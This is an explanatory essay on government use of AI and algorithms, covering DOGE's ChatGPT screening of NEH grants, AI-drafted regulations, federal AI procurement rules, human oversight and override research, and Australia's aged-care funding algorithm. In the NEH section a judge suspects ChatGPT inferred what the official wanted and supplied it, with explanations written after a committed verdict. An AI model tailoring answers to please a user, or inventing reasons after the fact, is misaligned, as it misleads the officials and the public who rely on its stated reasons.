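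NEH staff had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had not flagged. He pasted short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and include an explanation in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, says Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions this way.

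The words "at all" acted like a threshold close to zero, since almost any project about people has some connection with diversity. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the writings offered insight into Jewish thought.

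Asking for the verdict before the explanation may have made the explanations less useful. A language model produces text in sequence, so unless it works through the question beforehand, it commits to "Yes" before it has written any reasons. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* (Caputo, 2025) points out that American agencies must give the true reasons for their actions, not plausible ones made up afterwards. An explanation generated to follow a "Yes" looks a lot like a reason made up afterwards.

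McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That's plausible, but a vague question and thin descriptions could have produced the same answers. Running the 1,162 descriptions again with a definition of DEI, and without "at all", would help to tell these explanations apart.

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, had legal authority over the grants. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He objected that some of the rationales showed no connection with DEI and asked DOGE to let those projects continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and a colleague rejected his recommendation, and DOGE staff sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

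McMahon held that DOGE had no authority to choose the grants, and that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", PBS reported. Her reply fits Coglianese and Lehr's view that a machine has no purposes of its own, although the people who chose the purpose here lacked the authority to do so.

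ChatGPT may have mattered more for supplying reasons to cut grants than for choosing which ones to cut. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, so a "No" from ChatGPT cannot have saved many projects.

### Who instructs a model that drafts rules?

Changing a regulation can affect a whole industry rather than the one recipient of a cancelled contract or grant. In July 2025, The Washington Post reported on a leaked DOGE presentation about using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. According to ProPublica's later summary of the plan, DOGE's program would draft the necessary documents and government lawyers would edit them. DOGE had built the tool, so its engineers controlled the standing instructions.

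The Post reported that the housing department had used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. A department employee said the tool had wrongly flagged some regulations as going beyond what the law allowed. The White House said at the time that it had not approved any single plan. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office said DOGE no longer existed as a central body, although many of its staff had taken agency jobs.

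Under the Department of Transportation's plan, its own staff control the instructions. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords into Gemini and got back something resembling a proposed rule. One attendee recalled that it lacked the text that would become law. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

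A few keywords leave almost every value choice open. An instruction to draft a rule on brake inspections for freight trains, for example, doesn't specify how many injuries would justify another hour of delay, or whether small railways should be exempt. If the official doesn't answer these questions, the model may fill the gaps with whatever is common in the rules it learned from. The draft then looks finished, and its exemptions look as if someone chose them.

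One employee thought the department wanted its staff to "proofread this machine product". Proofreaders can catch a false citation, but they are less likely to notice an alternative missing from the model's draft. They would also have little time, because the general counsel, Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers.

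Faster drafting is valuable when a safety rule takes years to write, and an expert who already knows what the rule should do could use a model to draft the routine parts. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, told ProPublica that it made sense for agencies to try the tools, but with "a lot of skepticism".

By January 2026, the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule but had not yet published it. The use of AI in rulemaking was still experimental that summer, and lawyers were starting to consider how the results would fare in court. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described growing concern that agencies would struggle to explain and defend decisions made with AI. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn such decisions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for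 Federal Agencies* (2026).

### Whose values may an agency buy?

Federal policy on the values in language models focuses on the companies that supply them. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives DEI as an example of an ideological dogma.

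In a follow-up memo in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documentation about the model, an acceptable use policy, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. The order lets vendors show that they comply by disclosing their standing instructions to the model, and discourages agencies from demanding the model's learned parameters.

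Supporters can point to a real problem. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. The model's developer had tried to make the results more diverse, and a user who asked for an accurate picture could not see that choice. Requiring vendors to reveal such choices would help an agency whatever its politics.

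Critics object to the government's idea of neutrality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the policy would push companies to abandon work on reducing racial and gender bias, and so make their models less accurate. The order also singles out one set of ideas as dogma, which is hard to describe as neutral. Agencies decide whether a vendor has complied and can make it pay for removing a model that fails, so a cautious company has a reason to keep its model from giving answers that officials might dislike.

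The exception for what users request leaves a large gap. It lets a speechwriter ask for a one-sided draft, which is reasonable, but it also lets an agency give a neutral model a partisan instruction. The order came after the NEH terminations, but even if it had been in force, it would not have prevented them, because Fox supplied the question himself.

### How much does the wording matter?

Formatting alone can change how a language model responds to an instruction. In the 2023 paper *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi, Tsvetkov and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation. On one task, a Llama 2 model's accuracy varied by as much as 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

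Updating a model can matter as much as changing the prompt. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84 per cent of the time. The June version was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, partly because it was less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to.

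These are old models, the figure of 76 points is an extreme, and neither test involved a government decision. Current models are much more capable and probably cope better with stray punctuation. But even a perfect reader of English would give different answers to "Does this relate at all to DEI?" and "Is DEI the main purpose of this?", because the questions mean different things.

### Should agencies publish their instructions?

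Lavingia released the VA prompt himself, hoping that the whole government would use the script and that people could see how the VA was thinking about its contracts. The humanities scholars had to sue to learn what Fox had asked ChatGPT. His question was in the exhibits that ACLS and its allies filed in March 2026, eleven months after the scholars lost their grants.

Publication also makes a system easier to manipulate. After Lavingia released his code, VA contractors wrote to him asking how to keep their contracts. A company that knew the model read only the first 10,000 characters could mention patient care on page one. Having the model read the whole contract would help. An agency could also keep specific fraud signals confidential while publishing its definitions of terms such as "essential", since people are entitled to know the standard they have to meet.

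Lavingia's script was public for more than two months before ProPublica's detailed examination appeared, so publishing a prompt does not ensure that anyone checks it. Prompt wording that defines who qualifies, or what an agency can do without, should need the same approval as a written policy with the same effect. That may include public comment if the wording amounts to a new rule. Fixing a typing error should not require a minister's signature, but somebody should check that the correction has not changed any results.

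To make that check, an agency would have to save each version of its instructions, the model version and settings, and the documents exactly as the model received them, including any cuts. It could then rerun old cases whenever one of these changed, as it could before moving a threshold.

The ministry would need to compare which cases the system flags, not just how many. Suppose it tests a reworded prompt on 1,000 old claims, and each version recommends stopping 100 payments. If only 60 claims appear on both lists, the rewording would change the result for 80 families, with 40 newly losing their payments and 40 others keeping theirs.

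## Do officials who can override a system correct its mistakes?

An agency can rerun old cases to see what a new prompt or threshold would change, but it usually depends on the official handling each new case to catch mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents that make people responsible for catching such mistakes, and concluded that people mostly cannot do it.

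Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are significant. Another fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal system has a high impact. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that officials must be free to disagree with a system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant evidence themselves.

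Green finds problems with all three approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Discretion helps only if people can tell good advice from bad, but in experiments they often followed wrong predictions and rejected right ones. Explanations did not solve this, and sometimes made people trust a wrong recommendation more. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Part of the difficulty is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

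Oversight rules can also make a flawed system look safe. Wisconsin's highest court let judges use the COMPAS risk score as long as they exercised discretion, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that worried the court.

The human check also gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

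### Putting the burden of proof on the agency

Green proposes that "institutional oversight" replace human oversight as the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in a written report, which would need public review and approval.

The report would cover how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency could mostly automate the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that adding the algorithm improved decisions. The agency would also need evidence that its staff could oversee the system, and it could start collecting that evidence by watching people use the system in a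 laboratory.

This would make an agency's leaders answer for the system before anyone was harmed. But it treats people working alone as the safe default without making them pass a similar test. Some would fail it, like the Social Security judges whose approval rates varied so widely. A fairer test would compare the proposed system with the way the agency decides now.

### Experiments on people who receive advice

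Green's evidence came from research published by 2021, much of it done in laboratories. Some experiments on government decisions have had less gloomy results.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, call for more research on how such biases affect government. They had already run three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, although people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

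The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Even a neutral algorithm could therefore lead to biased decisions, because officials might override it for some people and not others.

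The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because they relied on an algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

Later work tested whether overseers notice when the advice itself discriminates, which matters in Europe because EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. For the European Commission research centre's study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make simulated hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others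 from one designed to be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow a fair system or a discriminatory one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews, the researchers found that participants put their companies' interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override. Government staff may have other priorities, but they would find discrimination just as hard to spot, because it is a pattern across many cases and each official sees one case at a time.

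### Call screeners and a faulty score

The best evidence that officials can catch mistakes comes from Allegheny County's child welfare hotline. After the county introduced its screening tool, a technical fault made it miscalculate some scores, sometimes by recording a zero where a family had a history with the authorities. Screeners saw the wrong score, but researchers could later work out the correct one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this fault to study screeners' decisions, since introducing errors deliberately would have been unethical. The data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

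The screeners took the tool into account. Before it existed, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have met its "mandatory" cut-off, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But they also used their own judgement. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. Caseworkers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of the first group and 15 per cent of the second, which suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

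The screeners were less good at catching false alarms. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases the tool displayed as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it displayed that way by mistake. Except at the very top of the scale, they declined to investigate about as often whether or not the score was inflated. This caution is understandable, because ignoring a real danger may leave a child to be hurt, while a needless investigation puts a family through a visit.

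De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest some reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records in a separate database, where the information was correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have only worked with a score might do worse.

The US veterans' department (VA) began automating parts of its high blood pressure claims in December 2021, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023). The inspectors found errors in 27 per cent of claims and traced them to automated summary sheets, some of which left out medications or gave inaccurate blood pressure readings. Staff who rely on a faulty summary can check it only by going back to the full file.

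### Judges who disagree with the score

Judges often override risk scores, but not always for the better. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently detained people whom a tool had recommended for release, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. A 2019 study of bail in Kentucky by Alex Albright, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants, and that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool was introduced.

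Studies like these usually compare periods, places or groups that may differ in other ways. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first randomised field trial of such scores. In randomly selected cases, a judge making initial release decisions received a recommendation along with scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for predicting whether defendants will miss court or commit new crimes. The judge decided the other cases without them.

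Measuring whether the judge's decisions improved is hard, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with these invented results:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, missed court or were arrested again | 100 | 110 |
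| Of these, had no further trouble | 600 | 610 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would cause no trouble if released. The judge released 10 more of these people with the score, so the score prevented about 10 unnecessary bail orders. It also led to the release of 10 more people who went on to miss court or be arrested. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is, as with the ministry's threshold.

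*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applied this approach to the real trial and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the language model result is weak evidence about current ones. It also applies to a model that decides alone. A judge advised by a language model might find its fluent written argument harder to reject than a number.

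*Man and Machine* (2026), a broader review of AI in judicial decisions, similarly concludes that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about why some judges respond to a tool's advice differently from others.

### How the VA discouraged overrides, then stopped checking them

Australia forbade overrides in aged care, but an agency can discourage them without a ban. In 2012, the US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced software that calculates how disabled a veteran is, which determines their monthly payment. Raters, the staff who decide these claims, could override the result. *Automated System Often Unjustly Boosts Veterans' Disability Benefits*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Huang, reported complaints from current and former employees that the software relied almost entirely on symptoms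 that veterans reported themselves.

In a test, Mark Adams, a retired rater, entered one veteran's reported symptoms and got a disability rating of 70 per cent. He then spent an hour adding five pieces of evidence from the file, including treatment records that did not support such severe symptoms, and got 70 per cent again. Adams thought a person would have chosen 30 per cent.

Raters overrode the software in fewer than 2 per cent of the 1.4 million decisions they made in 2014, according to *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey 2016). Raters said it was safer to accept the software's result because each override was flagged and sent to the VA's central office. In one case, a rater overrode a 70 per cent rating because the veteran had told a psychologist that he could work but preferred not to, and reviewers marked the override as an error. The VA said it tracked overrides to find defects in the software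 and decide what training its staff needed.

Krause, who writes for disabled veterans, read the same figure very differently in *WSJ Says New VA Disability Calculators Too Veteran Friendly*. Krause thought raters had been unlawfully stingy for years and that the software was finally treating veterans fairly. On this view, raters rarely overrode the software because it seldom made mistakes.

Scrutiny does not always stop people from overriding a system. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss mandatory cases, and still dismissed about a third of them. But scrutinizing staff only when they disagree with the system gives them a reason to agree with it.

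The VA later had the opposite problem. In January 2018, it made its quality teams responsible for reviewing overrides. It dropped the review procedures in February 2019 and removed the duty in July 2020. Staff had found that the lists of overrides took a long time to sort through and that most of the overrides were correct. By the time inspectors visited four regional offices, one had more than 15,000 overrides waiting for review, and all four had some from 2017 or 2018.

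The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined a sample of 244 overrides and estimated that staff made 50,800 in the six months to September 2024. About 5,200 of these were unwarranted, so staff were right to reject the software's warning or calculation roughly nine times in ten. That is a much better record than Green's review would suggest. The software applies written rules to documented facts, and a misapplied rule is easier to spot than a wrong prediction.

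The share of overrides that were unwarranted varied greatly by type of warning. Federal rules restrict when the VA can call veterans back for another medical examination, and almost three quarters of overrides of warnings about these rules were unwarranted. In one case, a rater ordered a needless examination and left a veteran's temporary 100 per cent rating in place when it should have fallen to 10 per cent, so the VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000. Another warning appears when a rater may be counting the same symptoms twice. Staff overrode it about 25,900 times, and around 18 per cent of those overrides were unwarranted.

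The inspectors sampled 24 overrides of the calculator that sets disability percentages and found nothing wrong with any of them. The VA's own study had judged only about 64 per cent of such overrides accurate. At that rate, the chance of all 24 being accurate would be 0.64^24, or about 1 in 45,000, so the two reviews were probably judging different things, or overrides from different periods. The VA had no published guidance on what a valid justification for an override should contain, and all 31 staff members whom the inspectors asked agreed that guidance would help.

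### What an override rate can tell you

Guidance from some regulators, reviewed by Green, suggests that officials' decisions should count as solely automated if the officials agree with an algorithm too often. But an override rate combines how often officials correct the system's mistakes with how often they replace correct results with wrong ones.

Let e be the share of results that are wrong, c the share of those that officials correct, and w the share of correct results that they wrongly override. Then

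override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w.

Here are three invented offices that each handle 10,000 cases and override 200 of them:

| | Wrong results from the system | Wrong results corrected | Correct results overridden | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Office C | 1,000 | 50 | 150 | 1,100 |

All three offices have an override rate of 2 per cent, about the same as the VA's in 2014. Office A has good software and attentive staff. Office B has terrible software and staff who catch a tenth of its mistakes. Office C's overrides do more harm than good, raising the number of wrong decisions from 1,000 to 1,100. So the override rate could not show whether the raters or Krause were right about the VA.

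A high override rate is equally ambiguous, because Office C could triple its overrides by making the same kinds of mistakes more often. An agency that set a minimum rate would also encourage staff to override correct results to reach the target.

To tell the offices apart, an agency would need to have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the system's answer, including cases where the official accepted the result. The VA's inspectors sampled only overrides, which can show how many overrides were unwarranted but not how many wrong results staff accepted. An agency could also insert known errors into closed cases and see who notices them, which would repeat Allegheny's accident without putting a family at risk.

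### When the goal is wrong for everyone

Allegheny's screeners could correct a faulty score because the right facts were in another database, but they could not have looked up whether removal to foster care was a good stand-in for harm, or whether the cut-off for mandatory investigation should have been 18 or 19.

Suppose a caseworker at the invented ministry handles 70 of the claims that the model scores at 0.60. About 42 of the payments are improper and 28 are proper, but the software stops them all because the threshold is 0.5. If the caseworker finds a payslip showing that the mother's overtime ended in March, she can release that payment. This corrects an error of fact, and she can defend the decision.

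But she may also think that a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a missed improper payment, which would justify a threshold of 0.9. She would then release all 70 payments, even if she knew nothing about the families beyond their scores. A colleague who kept to 0.5 would stop the same payments, so the families' income would depend on who opened their file. Her supervisor would also see that she had released 42 improper payments.

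Some judges may be doing much the same when they detain people whom a tool recommends for release. A judge who tolerates less risk than the tool's designers disagrees with the threshold but may accept the prediction, so these overrides are not necessarily all mistakes. But judges did not have to announce their stricter policy or apply it evenly, and in Kentucky it affected Black defendants more.

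Green argues that even perfect overseers could not fix a system with an unjust purpose. If they corrected every inaccurate prediction, critics would find it harder to argue that the agency should not use the system at all.

Overrides can still expose a bad setting if someone studies them together. If caseworkers keep releasing payments to parents with a single month of overtime, the ministry can change its form so that the next parent doesn't lose the money. The VA described this use in 2015, and it depends on staff giving their real reasons and someone reading them. It works less well for the 0.5 threshold, because most caseworkers who dislike it will apply it anyway, and the families who lose money as a result will not appear in the record of overrides.

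## What happens when officials are forbidden to override? The Australian aged care case

American raters can reject a result from the veterans' disability software, even if their managers dislike it. Assessors who evaluate older Australians for home care lost that power on 1 November 2025, when Australia launched Support at Home, a programme that pays for services such as physiotherapy to help older people stay at home. An algorithm in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire, now sets how much help each person gets.

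### From answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters information about their health, mobility and circumstances. The assessor can also use up to 11 standard clinical tests of things like mobility, memory and depression. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing that a complex assessment can take up to three hours and that about 24 per cent of assessments happen by phone.

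The algorithm uses these entries to assign the person one of eight funding levels for ongoing help at home (HelloCare, 2025). A separate algorithm puts them in a priority category, which affects how long they wait.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described the funding calculation in papers it released under freedom of information. The algorithm starts with what the person can and cannot do, then accounts for how far existing help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", which make one person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

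The department says the algorithm is not AI, because it follows fixed rules. The Aged Care Rules 2025, made under a new Aged Care Act, set out the criteria for each level. But a staff email from October 2025 acknowledges that the Rules leave out the equations for the compounding factors. These are regression equations, which normally take their weights from past cases. So a lawyer with the Rules and a client's answers could not always work out the client's level.

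Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help assessors write a support plan, which recommends services once the algorithm has set the funding.

An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, then issues the result. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the law did not allow a different answer. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, replied that the delegate's decision consisted of running the algorithm and confirming that the entries accurately represented the person. The delegate is thus responsible for the accuracy of the facts, and the result follows from rules that the government has already chosen.

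### Who took the override away?

Assessors could override the tool while the government was developing it. Prototyping began in 2020, and in 2022 assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people, in a small trial overseen by Flinders University. A national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments in three months, mainly to help refine the classification system.

The department then asked Taylor Fry, a consultancy, whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without determining funding. It thought such a system should run for a while before it affected funding. At that stage the department might still have left the final decision to a person, and Taylor Fry treated this as an important limit on its opinion. It wrote that whether the system could perform well enough to remove the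 human decision-maker was "out of scope for us to examine".

The review also found that fewer than 3 per cent of participants had completed the depression scale or either of two incontinence scales, probably because few people met the criteria for them. That is at most about 660 people for each scale, so the trial offered far less evidence about depression and incontinence than readers might expect from its total number of participants.

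Officials told the Senate that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. About a year later, in May 2025, a guide for assessors still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare.

On 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect, the department released a new assessment manual. It allowed assessors to use an override only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or to recommend residential care for someone who would not also receive ongoing home support. Nobody could use an override to move a person from home-support level 3 to level 4.

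The department prepared an answer for anyone who asked how it knew the algorithm would be right without assessors' clinical judgement. The answer was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments". A sample of that size can help estimate weights, but Taylor Fry had not considered whether the data justified taking the decision away from people.

The override button stayed on the screen because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases, but they had to give a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor overrides and to raise breaches of the guidance with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, those five-year contracts are worth A$1.5 billion, so the organisations had good reason to make sure their staff followed the guidance.

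The department told assessment organisations that it had clear legal guidance and that the Rules did not allow an ongoing classification different from the algorithm's. This explains why assessors had to comply, but not why the government wrote the Rules that way.

### One rule for everyone

The government's main reasons were consistency and equity. Greg Pugh, who runs the department's home support division, told senators that under the old programme people with similar needs got very different help, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors put about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. People had also built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

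Some of the regional gap could reflect older or sicker populations, and people may leave money unspent because they cannot find a provider. But a gap that wide is probably due in part to the habits of individual assessors, and a fixed rule can remove that part.

The department also pointed out that funds are limited. More money for one person can therefore mean less or later help for someone the assessor will never meet. Assessors naturally sympathise with the client in front of them, and if thousands of assessors each moved a few clients up a level, people still waiting would be worse off. This is the best argument for the ban, because it applies even if every override is kind and well reasoned.

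The argument depends on the formula being sound. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the tool is meant to make assessments consistent, but concludes that it also rations access and limits federal spending. The Inspector-General wants the government to publish the evidence behind the programme's main settings. The government could move everybody down a level and still treat similar people alike, so consistency alone cannot determine how generous those settings should be.

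Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* questions the formula itself. Experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and the algorithm was built on those scores. Experts can disagree, and nobody has studied how well the assessments predict which services people go on to use or how they fare. Because the target variable was expert opinion, the formula could match it closely and still give people too little help to stay at home.

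Open Forum also argues that each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. But random errors in separate tests can partly cancel out. Errors are more likely to add up if they share a cause, such as a phone call in which the assessor cannot see how somebody walks.

### What the review figures can show

An older person who disagrees with a funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department received 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate was about ten times as high.

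The department had finalised 606 of the review requests. It had changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The 132 decisions were 59 per cent of the 224 that reviewers changed, set aside or upheld, and 22 per cent of all 606 finalised requests. In April, officials had reported only 24 changes among 181 finalised reviews, or 13 per cent.

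None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a poor result. But the Inspector-General warns that formal complaints put a heavy burden on people who are vulnerable or lack support, so many with a poor result may never ask. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and if they kept up that pace, fewer than one person in a hundred requested a review.

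A successful review may not show a fault in the formula either. Reviewers presumably have to apply the same Rules, so they can more easily correct a wrong answer about someone's mobility than reject the level the formula assigns when the answers are accurate.

The tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, which can disable a person quickly, and on 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people who have it. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, called this a confession. The government had at least admitted that the priority settings did not suit people with the disease. A special rule can help a group with a shared diagnosis and a national charity, but it is less useful for a frail person with an unusual combination of common problems.

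### Changing the answers instead of the result

Until late June 2026, the software locked an assessment once the assessor had finalised it, even if the assessor later noticed a mistake. From 29 June, according to training materials described in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, a delegate could send an assessment back. The assessor could then edit the answers, and the algorithm would run again. The delegate could see both the old and new results.

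This is a sensible way to fix a typing error, but it also lets assessors indirectly change a result they think is wrong. Suppose Joan is 84 and her daughter helps her shower every morning. The assessor records that this help meets Joan's need, and the algorithm puts her at level 3. The assessor thinks Joan should be at level 4 because her daughter is exhausted and may soon stop. The assessor has written this in the notes, but the algorithm does not use them.

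With an override, the assessor would change Joan's level from 3 to 4 and explain why. The editing function instead allows the assessor to reopen the file and record that her daughter's help only partly meets her need. If the new answer takes Joan to level 4, she gets the money.

The assessor may honestly believe the new answer, since "meets" is a matter of judgement. But the file now records a different fact about Joan rather than a disagreement with the algorithm. The department can count how many results changed after editing, but it cannot easily tell which edits corrected mistakes and which were made because the assessor disagreed with the formula. If it later uses these assessments to refine the algorithm, as it did with earlier ones, it will treat those disagreements as data about older people's lives.

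The change could also bring back the inconsistency that the ban was meant to end, because a strict assessor would keep Joan's first answer and a more flexible one would reconsider it. Earlier in June the department had started telling assessors more about how their entries affect the result, which helps them avoid mistakes but also shows them which answers to reconsider.

If every answer is clearly correct but the level still seems wrong, an honest assessor has nothing to edit. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a workaround that let the department avoid admitting a problem, and said it would create extra inefficiencies. Such inefficiencies matter because about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office.

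The government later added an escalation pathway for complex cases in which the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including on appeals. Liao reports that assessors could still change only the system's inputs, and that the algorithm's funding result remained final.

### Parliament and the Ombudsman respond

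The Senate questioned officials about the tool at a hearing on 1 April 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Public Hearings*). The officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

Two weeks later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). MND Australia, the motor neurone disease charity, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry limited to complaints could miss the algorithm itself. The two concerns need different remedies, because oversight would help people whose assessors notice a bad result, whereas a fault in the algorithm's weights affects everybody, including those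 whose assessors see nothing unusual.

Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output on clinical grounds and require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm was wrong would have a right to reassessment. The Senate passed the bill, but the House of Representatives has not. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

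In a report published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman was concerned that assessors could not change a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The commission had recommended that people be able to understand an automated decision, have it reviewed and see the rules behind it, and that a watchdog check how agencies automate decisions.

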